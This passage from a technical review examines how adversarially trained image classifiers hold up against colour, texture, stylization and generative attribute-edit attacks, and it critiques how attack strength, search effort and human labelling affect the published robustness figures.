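where γ converts RGB to CIELAB and the two numbers N_k^a and N_k^b are random draws from the allowed range. The factor n/N keeps the early trials mild. ColorFool stops when the classifier's prediction changes.

Shamsabadi and colleagues ran it on three versions of a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training, one used prototype conformity loss (PCL), which pushes the network's internal representations of different classes apart, and one added adversarial training to PCL. The success rates were:

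| Training | BIM | Random hue and saturation search | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| PCL | 56.0% | 89.6% | 100% |
| PCL and adversarial training | 50.0% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The defended network has essentially no resistance to ColorFool, but it is a weak stand-in for a standard Lp-trained model. It was trained on a mix of clean images and BIM images, at a budget that Shamsabadi and colleagues don't state, and BIM still fooled it half the time.

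Every ColorFool success rate is above 99%, so the last column can't show whether adversarial training helped or hurt. The hue and saturation search succeeds less often, which leaves differences visible, and adversarial training raised its success rate by seven points over PCL alone. This agrees with the harm Hsiung and colleagues measured under whole-image changes, though the table includes no network with adversarial training but without PCL.

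On pictures this small, ColorFool may do little more than shift the colour of the whole image. In the published formula, all the non-sensitive regions share one pair of random numbers, so an image in which the segmentation model finds no person, plant, water or sky gets a single shift in a and b. A variant that ignores the regions did just as well on the fully defended network, at 99.8%.

### The Wood and Texture attacks

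White-box results for a texture-like attack on Lp-trained models do exist, in the unforeseen-adversaries benchmark of Kang and colleagues. Their Wood attack overlays the image with rings like the grain of a plank. The rings come from the function

$$F(x,y)=\sin\!\big(\sqrt{x^2+y^2}\big)$$

and PGD adjusts the inputs to this function, which alters the pattern. On ImageNet it takes 80 steps of 0.005, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 on the adjustments at the medium strength. People could still name the object in 91.4% of Wood images, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. Wood lays a new pattern over the object, whereas tAdv alters the object's own texture, so the two may not agree.

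| ImageNet model | Clean | Wood | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 6.3% | 8% |
| ResNet-50, undefended, with CutMix | 78.6% | 15.5% | 20% |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained, budget 5 | 56.1% | 19.4% | 35% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained, 8/255 | 54.5% | 23.9% | 44% |
| Swin-base, undefended | 85.3% | 24.6% | 29% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended | 87.3% | 34.4% | 39% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, undefended | 86.1% | 39.7% | 46% |
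| ViT-base, L-infinity-trained, 4/255 | 76.8% | 47.2% | 61% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity-trained, 4/255 | 76.1% | 47.9% | 63% |

On the Wood attack, ResNet-50's carry-over is 17.6 points for L-infinity training and 13.1 for L2 training, even though clean accuracy falls by 21.6 and 20.0 points respectively. Both training budgets are larger than usual for ImageNet. Wood is one of the exceptions to the overall pattern, as L2 training has the higher average accuracy over all eight core attacks (13.9% against 10.0%).

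Even without adversarial training, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, raises the same ResNet-50's accuracy under attack by 9.2 points without lowering its clean accuracy. Swin-base, a newer undefended network, slightly beats the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. The two best models in the table combine a newer architecture with L-infinity training, but the table has no undefended version of either, so we can't tell from it how much of their accuracy comes from the training.

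DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on a very large image collection, had 15.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, which is remarkable for a model with no adversarial training. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% when Kang and colleagues added the stronger attacks from AutoAttack. The Wood attack also uses PGD, so DINOv2's 39.7% accuracy under that attack may be just as inflated.

#### Optimized, transferred and random rings

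Kang and colleagues also tested the Wood attack with random rings and with rings optimized on another model, using 1,000 images. The undefended ResNet-50 was 55.7% accurate with random rings, compared with 75.2% on the clean images. Most of the accuracy loss in the table above therefore comes from optimizing the rings.

The comparison for an L-infinity-trained Swin-small, with 71.1% clean accuracy, bears directly on cAdv and tAdv:

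| Rings | Accuracy of the L-infinity-trained Swin-small |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.4% |
| Optimized on an undefended ResNet-50 | 65.8% |
| Optimized on the Swin-small itself | 42.3% |

With Wood, accuracy fell by 5 points in a transfer test from an undefended ResNet-50, the test design that Bhattad and colleagues used, and by 29 points under the white-box attack. The transferred rings did no more harm than random ones, although Kang and colleagues found that transferred attacks are generally stronger than random ones. These runs were apparently milder than the main benchmark, since the white-box attack left the undefended ResNet-50 with 30.8% accuracy instead of 6.3%. If tAdv behaves at all like Wood, its low transfer rates are almost no guide to how an Lp-trained model would do under a direct attack.

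#### Training on other attacks

Dai and colleagues (2025) report Wood accuracy for networks trained on a range of attacks. An L2-trained network had 90.04% accuracy on clean images and 49.22% under Wood, while one trained on Wood itself reached 78.83% under Wood. Training on Glitch, an attack that greys the image and shifts its colour channels sideways in horizontal bands, gave 50.93% under Wood but 0% under an L-infinity attack, so a network evidently doesn't need to resist small pixel changes to reach this level of Wood accuracy. With a small regularization penalty added, L2 training reached 50.62% under Wood and training on elastic warping, a spatial attack, reached 62.29%. On these figures, training on a spatial attack prepares a network for Wood better than L2 training does.

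The benchmark's Texture attack comes closer to testing whether a classifier depends on texture. An edge detector finds the outlines of objects, and the attack paints them black. It then whitens every other pixel by an amount set separately for each one, so at full strength only a line drawing is left. On ImageNet it runs for 80 steps with limits of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.2. Like the HSV attack, Texture is missing from the headline score and from the tables of accuracy by model.

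### Stylized images

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed texture without any attack. They used AdaIN, a style-transfer network, at full strength to repaint each test photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps the outlines of objects but replaces their surface texture with the painting's. It usually changes colours too, so it doesn't test texture alone.

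They trained ResNet-18s on two datasets: Caltech-256, with 257 categories, and Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels. Because Lp training lowers clean accuracy, they added a useful control, an undefended network whose training they cut short so that its clean accuracy was about as low. They report accuracy only on images that the model had classified correctly before stylization:

| ResNet-18 | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, stylized | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, stylized |
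|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 83.32% | 16.83% | 72.02% | 7.25% |
| Undefended, training cut short | 69.04% | 9.75% | 60.35% | 7.16% |
| L-infinity-trained, 8/255 | 66.41% | 19.75% | 54.42% | 18.81% |
| L-infinity-trained, 4/255 | 72.22% | 21.10% | 61.85% | 20.51% |
| L-infinity-trained, 1/255 | 79.11% | 22.07% | 69.42% | 18.31% |
| L2-trained, budget 12 | 65.24% | 20.14% | 53.44% | 19.33% |
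| L2-trained, budget 4 | 74.12% | 22.53% | 64.24% | 21.05% |

Every Lp-trained model does better on stylized images than both undefended models, and the control rules out low clean accuracy as the reason. Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture.

The advantage shrinks when the count includes images that a model already misclassified before stylization. Multiplying the two Caltech-256 columns gives the share of all test images that a model classified correctly both before and after. This share is 14.0% for the undefended network, 13.1% for the L-infinity-trained one at 8/255 and 17.5% for the one at 1/255, so the model with the most L-infinity training does slightly worse than the undefended one. On Tiny ImageNet, the Lp-trained networks in the table do better by either measure, with 10.2% to 13.5% compared with 5.2% for the undefended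 network.

More Lp robustness didn't make the networks more tolerant of new textures. The Caltech-256 network trained at 1/255 was more accurate on stylized images than the one trained at 8/255, even though its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was only 1.70%, compared with 31.16% for the other network. A small amount of adversarial training seems to provide the whole benefit.

The stylized accuracies are all low, even though each photograph was tested with only one random painting. An attacker who could try a thousand paintings per photograph and keep the most damaging one would lower accuracy much further, as Hosseini and Poovendran did with a thousand random colour shifts. These results therefore measure how well an Lp-trained model handles an unfamiliar texture, but they don't give a lower bound on its accuracy under an attack such as tAdv.

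## Testing with attribute edits made by generative models

An attribute edit changes something a person could name, such as hair colour, age or the presence of glasses, and leaves the rest of the picture mostly unchanged. The attacker makes edits with a generative model, a neural network that produces images, and looks for one that fools the classifier. cAdv similarly searches the inputs of a pretrained network, but its network can only change colours.

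Much of the evidence comes from photographs of faces, and little of it concerns Lp-trained models. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reduced an L-infinity-trained face classifier to 10% accuracy, apparently on a test set of only 30 photographs. On ImageNet, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* that Lp training made a ResNet-50 much harder to fool with changes to fine detail, but easier to fool with changes to large features such as shape. None of the four attack papers discussed here has a CIFAR-10 result.

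### Editing faces with Fader Networks and AttGAN

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) used the simplest kind of attribute attack on a small undefended network that classifies faces as male or female. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as "smiling".

Their first editing tool, the Fader Network, uses an encoder to turn the photograph into a compact internal description and a decoder to turn that description, plus a list of attribute values, back into a picture. Training removes the attributes from the description, so the decoder has to take them from the list. Changing the value for glasses should then add glasses without changing the face. Their second tool, AttGAN, trains the decoder until another network recognizes the requested attributes in the decoder's output,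 without removing attributes from the description.

With G for the editing network, x for the photograph and a for the attribute values, the edited picture is x̃ = G(x, a). The attack adjusts a to minimize the same loss as ReColorAdv, the lead of the correct class's score over the highest wrong one. The gradient passes back through the classifier and the editing network to the attribute values, and the weights of both networks stay fixed. The search stops when the prediction changes. (As in the ReColorAdv paper, the printed formula has the two scores swapped. That version is already zero for a correctly classified picture, so the attack would stop without changing anything.)

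The attacker therefore controls very few numbers, between one and six in these experiments. Each may range from −3 to 3 in the Fader Networks and from −1 to 1 in AttGAN. Joshi and colleagues compared the optimized attack with ten random settings per photograph, of which they kept the most damaging. The accuracies on 500 photographs were:

| Editing network | Attributes | Optimized edit | Worst of 10 random edits |
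|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, one attribute | glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| same | age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| same | nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network, three attributes | glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| same | age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| same | glasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Three Fader Networks in a row | glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
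| same | age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN | glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | the same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

(The paper gives the classifier's clean accuracy as 99.7% in one place and 95.6% in another.)

In the AttGAN rows, the optimized attack left accuracy at 70.4%, while ten random draws reduced it to 32.8%. The optimizer therefore searched poorly even with only five numbers to adjust, and 70.4% is a poor measure of the classifier's robustness. The attack on the chained networks has a similar problem. Editing nose shape alone left 14.0% accuracy, but editing nose shape, glasses and age in a chain left 18.0%, even though the chain gives the attacker more freedom. Each network in the chain blurs the picture a little, which may have hindered the search.

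A small theorem in the paper supports the idea that more attributes help the attacker. It concerns a linear classifier, with a weight vector ŵ of length 1, that separates two Gaussian clouds of spread σ centred at θ* and −θ*. The attacker adds a vector from a k-dimensional subspace with orthonormal basis U and may change no coordinate by more than ε. If the bracket below isn't negative, the probability of an error is at most

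$$\exp\left(-\frac{\big(\langle\hat w,\theta^*\rangle-k\,\lVert U\rVert_{\infty,1}\,\lVert\hat w^{T}U\rVert_\infty\,\epsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Other things being equal, the bracket shrinks and the guarantee weakens as k grows. Joshi and colleagues note that this analysis doesn't apply directly to deep networks.

The study attacked no Lp-trained model, so its results can't show whether such models' robustness carries over to attribute edits. For comparison with pixel attacks, it gave PGD an L-infinity budget of 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, because the attribute edits changed some pixels by that much. That budget is large enough to turn every photograph into a uniform grey square, yet PGD still left 26.2% accuracy. The PGD attack must have been poorly tuned, so outperforming it is weak evidence that the attribute attack is strong.

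### SemanticAdv: mixing two sets of features

Qiu and colleagues used StarGAN, another network that edits attributes, and gave the attacker far more freedom. They first make an ordinary edit, such as blond hair in place of black. The attack then mixes the internal features of the original and edited versions:

$$f^*=\beta\odot G_{enc}(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot G_{enc}(x,c^{new}),\qquad x^*=G_{dec}(f^*)$$

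G_enc and G_dec are the encoder and decoder, c is the list of original attributes and c^new is the edited list. The weights β lie between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means that every position and channel in the feature map has its own weight. The attack optimizes these weights with Adam and adds a penalty on the squared differences between neighbouring positions:

$$L_{smooth}(\beta)=\sum_{h,w}\lVert\beta_{h+1,w}-\beta_{h,w}\rVert_2^2+\sum_{h,w}\lVert\beta_{h,w+1}-\beta_{h,w}\rVert_2^2$$

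Most of the experiments concern face verification, where a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. The attack tries to make the network match one person to another chosen beforehand. On an undefended ResNet-101, it succeeded in 100% of cases when it used separate feature weights, but in 0.08% when it used a single weight to interpolate between the two attribute lists.

A successful "blond hair" attack doesn't mean that the classifier depends on hair colour, since smoothly changing the hair from black to blond almost never fooled it. The attack needs thousands of small local choices between the two versions. Qiu and colleagues found that edits to skin or hair colour succeeded more often than edits to the mouth or eyebrows, and concluded that the networks handle local shape better than colour. But the colour edits also cover more of the face, so the attack can change more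 pixels, which may fully explain their higher success rate.

The test of adversarial training used a different task, in which ResNet-50s learned to tell ten CelebA celebrities apart. The Lp-trained version used Mądry-style training with seven PGD steps and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| ResNet-50, ten people | Clean | 20-step PGD, 8/255 | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.3% | not given | 0% |
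| L-infinity-trained | 86.7% | 46.7% | 10% |

Under SemanticAdv, the L-infinity-trained network classified 10% of the test photographs correctly and the undefended network classified none correctly. The test set was a tenth of the photographs of ten people, and it may have held only 30, since every percentage in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth. If so, the L-infinity-trained network classified three photographs correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 2% to 27%, and the difference between the networks could easily be chance.

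Qiu and colleagues don't state whether they optimized these images on the tested network, whether the attack was targeted, or how many edits they tried per photograph. In their verification tests they tried 17 attributes and sometimes counted a success if any one of them worked, which would make a large difference here. The 10% is evidence that L-infinity training doesn't solve the problem on this tiny task, but it doesn't support much more than that.

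### Perturbing features inside an ImageNet generator

Dunn and colleagues come closest to an attribute test on ImageNet, although their attack has no named attributes. They used BigGAN, a network that generates a picture of a requested ImageNet class from a list of random numbers. Its early layers settle broad matters such as shape and layout, and its late layers settle edges and textures. The attack adds a perturbation to the output of each layer as the picture forms:

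$$a_i=g_i(a_{i-1})+p_i\odot\sigma_i$$

Here g_i is layer i, a_i is its output and p_i is the perturbation. σ_i holds the usual spread of each neuron's output, so that a given perturbation matters about as much for neurons whose output varies little as for those whose output varies a lot. In one example, the attack made the classifier label a volcano as a goldfish by darkening the sky, adding lava and a rocky outcrop, and retouching the trees and cloud.

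The attack is white-box and targeted. It starts with a limit of 1 on the combined L2 size of all the perturbations, takes a gradient step, multiplies the limit by 1.03 and adds 0.1, and repeats until the classifier outputs the target class. The published result is the average size at which that happened, so a higher number means a more robust classifier:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | All 18 layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
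|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.2% | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, undefended | 85.2% | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 57.9% | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained, 4/255 | 55.5% | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

The paper gives the L2 training budget as 0.3, probably a misprint for 3. The network's clean accuracy is close to the 55.3% that Croce and Hein measured for an ImageNet model at a budget of 3, and training at a tenth of that budget should reduce accuracy much less.

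Among the ResNet-50s, Lp training raised the size needed in the last six layers by a factor of 14 to 19 but cut it to about a third in the first six. Dunn and colleagues suggest that undefended networks rely mainly on fine features such as texture, and that Lp training makes them rely more on coarse features, which the early layers control. Zhang and Zhu's results on stylized images are consistent with this explanation. The harm from coarse changes is also consistent with the losses that Hsiung and colleagues measured under whole-image brightness shifts.

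The paper's abstract limits its claim that adversarial training is "counterproductive" to coarse changes. When the attacker may perturb every layer, the Lp-trained ResNet-50s withstand perturbations more than eight times as large as the undefended ResNet-50 does. But they do no better than the undefended EfficientNet, which has a newer architecture and far higher clean accuracy.

The exact sizes are somewhat doubtful. An attacker who may perturb all 18 layers could choose to perturb only the middle six, so the smallest perturbation needed across all 18 can't be larger than the smallest needed in the middle six. For three of the four classifiers, the table lists a larger one (36 against 21 for the L2-trained network), so the search evidently overshoots the minimum. The search's size limit also grows at an increasing rate, which exaggerates differences. A perturbation that always uses its full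 allowance reaches a size of 33 in about 72 steps and 89 in about 104. The reversal in the first six layers appears in both Lp-trained networks when compared with either undefended one, so its direction is believable, but "three times less robust" is too precise.

These sizes don't convert into robust accuracy either. The closest measure is the attack's success rate with all layers open, when it fooled each of the four classifiers on more than 80% of its starting pictures.

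On MNIST, a set of small greyscale handwritten digits, an L2-trained network was more robust than an undefended one to changes in the generator's late layers and about equally robust to changes in the early ones. Dunn and colleagues attribute the absence of the loss of robustness seen on ImageNet to MNIST's low resolution, which leaves little difference between coarse and fine features. CIFAR-10 images are nearly as small, so the loss may not appear there either.

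### Generating the whole picture

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did without an original photograph. Their generator g produces a picture from random numbers z and a class, and the attack searches for numbers that give, say, a "3" that the classifier reads as an "8":

$$-\log f(t\mid x)\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(s\mid x)\;+\;\lambda_1\,\overline{\max(0,\;|z-z^0|-\epsilon)}$$

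Here x = g(z, s) is the generated picture, s is the intended class and t is the wrong one. The first term favours pictures that the attacked classifier labels t. The second uses a separate classifier, c, to check that the picture still looks like class s. The third, averaged over all the random numbers in z, penalizes any that move more than ε from their starting values z⁰, so that different starts give different pictures. λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. A variant also adds faint pixel noise. The attack was white-box, and all three target classifiers had been adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations. For SVHN and CelebA, the training budget varied at random up to 16/255.

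| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy | PGD success | Generated pictures | Generated pictures with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry's network | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, male or female, ResNet | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The success rate in the last two columns is the share of generated pictures that people assigned to the intended class. It doesn't measure how often the classifier fails, because the algorithm keeps drawing new starting numbers until it finds a picture that fools the classifier, and only those pictures are counted. A more robust classifier might slow the search without changing the rate. Song and colleagues also ran no white-box attack on undefended versions of these networks, so we can't calculate a carry-over from the table.

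The transfer test includes undefended networks. On images generated to attack Mądry's MNIST network, an adversarially trained ResNet had 93.7% accuracy and an undefended one had 92.7%. When the attack also added pixel noise, their accuracies were 84.9% and 73.8%, respectively. Adversarial training helped noticeably only when the attack included pixel noise, the kind of change used in training.

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps. The 2025 attack by Jiang and colleagues is one example, but its tests on an adversarially trained model are transfer tests and have the same limits as the tests of cAdv and tAdv.

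### Reconstruction errors and changed labels

Attribute edits can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the classifier's robustness to the attribute. One is that the editing network usually blurs or distorts the photograph slightly, even when every attribute is left at its original value.

A tester can measure this by passing each test photograph through the network unedited and reporting the accuracy on the results. The total loss then splits into two parts:

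$$A_{clean}-A_{attack}=(A_{clean}-A_{rec})+(A_{rec}-A_{attack})$$

If a classifier has 85% accuracy on the originals, 60% on unedited reconstructions and 40% under attack, the generator's reconstruction accounts for 25 of the 45 points lost. The Lp-trained and undefended models each need a separate measurement of accuracy on reconstructions, because blur that removes fine detail may hurt one more than the other.

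Qiu and colleagues reduced the reconstruction damage by first adjusting the input until its reconstruction matched the original photograph. They also reported a baseline for their undefended verification networks. Reconstructions matched the target person in at most 0.23% of cases, and ordinary attribute edits in at most 0.31%, so nearly all of the attack's success came from the optimization. However, this baseline counts only matches with one chosen stranger, so it would miss a reconstruction too poor for the network to recognize anyone. Qiu and colleagues give no baseline for the L-infinity-trained classifier. The random edits used by Joshi and colleagues can't substitute for one, because they combine reconstruction damage with the effect of changed attributes.

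The edit may also change the correct answer. Colour attacks carry this risk too, but a generator can redraw the object itself. If an attack on a male-or-female classifier adds a moustache and heavier eyebrows to a woman's face, many people would also answer "man", so the classifier's "man" is hardly an error. Joshi and colleagues edited those same attributes and report no human check of the edited images. Qiu and colleagues asked 77 people only which of two pictures looked more reasonable, which doesn't establish that the person pictured is still recognizable.

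A second classifier isn't enough to establish a picture's label. *AT-GAN* (2019), a later paper on generated adversarial pictures, points out that the checking classifier in Song and colleagues' method can accept pictures that don't look realistic to people. Song and colleagues paid five workers to label each picture and took the majority answer. They avoided CIFAR-10 because its classes are more ambiguous for workers than digits or faces, which partly explains the gap in the evidence.

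Dunn and colleagues also used five judges, and had them check the starting pictures before any perturbation. The judges rejected more than a quarter of these because BigGAN had failed to generate the requested class. They were also inconsistent. In three runs on the L-infinity-trained network they rejected 39 to 43 starting pictures, but in the fourth they rejected 69, although the pictures were nearly the same.

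When a perturbation changed the true class, Dunn and colleagues counted the attack as a failure. This somewhat overstates the classifier's robustness, because the search stops at the first picture classified as the target class and might have found a valid one by continuing. They also tried capping the size of the perturbation, which is an option for testers who can't pay for judges. A low cap misses valid attacks and a high one lets in pictures whose class has changed, so someone still has to look at a sample of pictures to choose the cap.

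## Setting attack strength so that results can be compared

One CIFAR-10 classifier with Mądry-style training keeps 8.4% accuracy under a published colour attack, while another keeps 70.8% under a different published attack. The two classifiers have almost the same clean accuracy, and both attacks can shift hue through the whole colour wheel. Most of the 62-point gap must therefore come from what else each attack could change and how thoroughly it searched.

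Attack strength depends on the budget and its units, the colour space, the search effort, the attacker's access to the model, the attack's goal, which images count toward the result, and whether people still see the original class in the altered image. Several of these choices can change a result by more than the difference between two training methods.

### The budget, its units and the colour space

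Two attacks that both let saturation change by 0.3 can be quite different. Hosseini and Poovendran add a number to the saturation, while Hsiung and colleagues multiply it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. The difference matters most for greyish pictures. A dull pixel with a saturation of 0.2 can reach 0.5 by addition but only 0.26 by multiplication. For a vivid pixel at 0.9, the two rules nearly agree, since both can raise it to 1 and the lowest values are 0.6 by addition and 0.63 by multiplication.

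Lp budgets have the same problem. Kang and colleagues list L2 training budgets of up to 4,800, while the usual ImageNet budget is 3. Their L-infinity budgets run from 1 to 32, so these evidently use the 0 to 255 pixel scale. If the L2 budgets use it too, 4,800 is about 18.8 on the 0 to 1 scale, still about six times the usual budget.

The same numerical bound allows different amounts of change in different colour spaces. ReColorAdv's CIELUV bound of 0.06 lets lightness change by 6 units out of 100. Under the standard conversion, raising a mid-grey pixel's lightness from 50 to 56 adds about 15/255 to each of its RGB values. ReColorAdv's RGB bound of 0.1 lets each value change by 25.5/255. Laidlaw and Feizi judged that these two bounds produce similar total change, yet TRADES was 22 points less accurate under the CIELUV version of the attack.

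An undefended model is a poor test of whether the attack budget matters. Laidlaw and Feizi also tried RGB bounds that follow the eye's sensitivity (0.1 for red, 0.05 for green and 0.15 for blue), and accuracy on an undefended network went from 8.2% to 8.4%. The network was already misclassifying nearly every image, so it couldn't show much of a difference. The same comparison on an Lp-trained model would be more informative.

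### Search effort

Laidlaw and Feizi ran their main CIFAR-10 tests with both 100 and 300 optimization steps:

| Model | CIELUV recolouring, 100 steps | CIELUV recolouring, 300 steps | With L-infinity noise, 100 steps | With L-infinity noise, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on CIELUV recolouring | 50.2% | 45.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| L-infinity-trained | 55.4% | 50.6% | 12.7% | 8.9% |
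| TRADES | 64.8% | 59.2% | 29.0% | 22.0% |

Raising the attack from 100 to 300 steps lowered accuracy under recolouring by 5.6 points for TRADES and 4.8 for the L-infinity-trained model, but by only 1.4 for the undefended one. A short attack therefore exaggerates carry-over. For the L-infinity-trained ResNet-32, carry-over falls from 51.0 points at 100 steps to 47.6 at 300. The combined attack lowered TRADES's accuracy by another seven points. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that combined attacks need more steps because they have more parameters to optimize.

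These figures don't show that 300 steps are enough. Tripling the number again might lower accuracy by another five points or not at all. To check, a tester can keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. The tester should do this on the Lp-trained model, because the undefended model reaches its lowest accuracy after fewer steps.

Changing how an attack searches can also change how models rank. Hsiung and colleagues ranked the top ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's L-infinity leaderboard under their combined attack, once applying the image changes in random order and once in a learned order. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their correlations with the AutoAttack ranking were somewhat higher, at 0.36 and 0.38. Correlations from only ten models are imprecise, especially if the models have similar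 accuracy. Even so, two versions of the same attack should agree more closely than this, so a ranking from only one of them is unreliable.

### Access, goal and the images that count

The Wood attack did far more harm to an L-infinity-trained network when run directly on it than when transferred from another model. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a study of how visible such attacks are to people, ran cAdv directly on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with L-infinity training at 4/255. The attack succeeded on 30.8% of the images, compared with 10.0% to 19.4% in the transfer test by Bhattad and colleagues. The two tests used different models and images, and probably different goals, so the gap can't be attributed to direct access to the model alone. There seems to be no direct test of tAdv on an Lp-trained model.

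The attack's goal can matter more than the model. On ImageNet ResNet-50s, the random hue and saturation search has three published success rates:

| Source | Model | Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattad and colleagues | undefended | targeted | 1.20% |
| Fazlija and colleagues | L-infinity-trained | untargeted | 14.2% |
| Shamsabadi and colleagues | undefended | untargeted | 88.9% |

The success rates in the last two rows differ by a factor of six, but L-infinity training may not be the cause. On CIFAR-10, the search succeeded against Mądry's model on about 90% of the images the model had classified correctly. The choice of images may explain part of the difference. Fazlija and colleagues hand-picked 2,966 validation images that each contained a single ImageNet object and that the model classified correctly. Their description suggests that they favoured images on which the model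 was most confident, which are harder to attack than average. Treating the 14.2% as evidence of carry-over would require a result for an undefended ResNet-50 under the same attack, with the same settings and images.

Whether initially misclassified images count is a smaller matter, but it affects published numbers. Hsiung and colleagues give their Mądry-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 a clean accuracy of 87.0%, an attack success rate of 19.3% under hue changes and a robust accuracy of 70.8%. The first two figures imply

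$$87.0\% \times (1-0.193) = 70.2\%$$

The missing 0.6 points are presumably images that the model misclassified before the attack and classified correctly after it. On ImageNet, the same calculation for the undefended ResNet-50 gives 50.0%, compared with a published 50.9%.

The random search could produce a larger error of this kind. As published, it stops when the prediction changes, even if the new prediction is correct. Mądry's model misclassifies 12.7% of the test images before any attack. If Hosseini and Poovendran also ran the search on those images, and it changed the prediction to the correct class for a fifth of them, those would contribute 2.5 of the 8.4 points. A stricter rule avoids this by counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly both unmodified and at every setting the attack tries.

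### Whether people still see the original class

A prediction that differs from the original label is an error only if the altered image still shows what it showed before. Researchers have used image distances, preference scores and realism ratings as evidence that it does, but none of these directly measures whether the content is the same.

Laidlaw and Feizi used LPIPS, an image distance computed with a neural network, to compare ReColorAdv, L-infinity noise and their combination at a range of bounds. Combining the attacks greatly raised the error rate but barely raised LPIPS, and sometimes lowered it. At any given error rate, a combined attack had the lowest LPIPS.

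This makes LPIPS useful as a common scale for attacks whose budgets have different units. A tester could set a recolouring attack and a noise attack to the same average LPIPS and compare accuracies. But LPIPS measures distance from the original picture, and a red truck turned purple may be far from the original and still obviously a truck.

Bhattad and colleagues published human preference scores for cAdv and tAdv alongside the success rates. A preference score records how often people pick one picture over another, so it depends on the picture used for comparison. It also applies only to the images in the study, which came from attacks on undefended networks. A network with Lp training may need larger changes before it fails. Fazlija and colleagues found cAdv's colour patches more prominent in their own images than in the examples its developers had published. They suggest that their robust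 model may have required stronger changes, or that the developers chose flattering examples.

Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate pictures on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person saw 50 untouched photographs and 50 images produced by one of six attacks. Three of the attacks change colour, including Natural Color Fool, which recolours regions of a picture with colours that are common in real scenes.

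| Attack on the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hue and saturation search | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible only if the two mean ratings were within 0.2 of each other. None of the six attacks met this threshold, and the gaps for the colour attacks were between 2.0 and 2.7. Participants had just read about recolouring and practised spotting it, so casual viewers might notice less.

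Success rates alone don't show how altered the images look. People rated images from cAdv and Natural Color Fool as about equally artificial, yet one attack fooled the model three times as often as the other. The random search had the lowest success rate of the three, but its images also looked the least altered.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human ratings. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight image-quality measures into one ranking, which put Natural Color Fool first, although people had rated its images the most artificial. They also tested 15 metrics that, like LPIPS, compare an image with its original. Even the best rarely correlated with human ratings above 0.3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ranked the three colour attacks in the same order as people did, for under $5 instead of about £215 for a full human study. But it rated the images from one diffusion-based attack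 as real on average, while people leaned towards "modified".

Even a good realism rating does not show whether people would still give an image its original label, which is what matters for a robustness test. A picture of a green dog, for example, looks modified, but people would still label it a dog. Fazlija and colleagues include an unchanged human label in their definition of an adversarial example, but their participants judged only whether a picture looked modified.

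A more direct test would show people only the attacked picture and ask them to name the class, as in the Wood benchmark. On CIFAR-10, they would choose from only ten classes. With 200 pictures and 90% agreement, the standard error is about two percentage points.

The sample should come from the images that fooled the model, because those determine the result. The 8.4% accuracy implies successful attacks on about 79% of the test set. If people found that one in ten of those images no longer showed the original class, and the tester stopped counting them as errors, accuracy would rise to about 16%.

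### Why similar models kept 8.4% and 70.8%

The two hue tests differ in nearly every setting at once:

| Setting | Random search (2018) | Hue attack (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | any shift, wraps around the wheel | any shift, clipped in the printed formula |
| Saturation | adds up to ±1 by the last try | no change |
| Search | up to 1,000 random tries | ten gradient steps of about 45° |
| Model | Mądry's released network | a ResNet-50 with Mądry-style training |
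| Clean accuracy | 87.3% | 87.0% |
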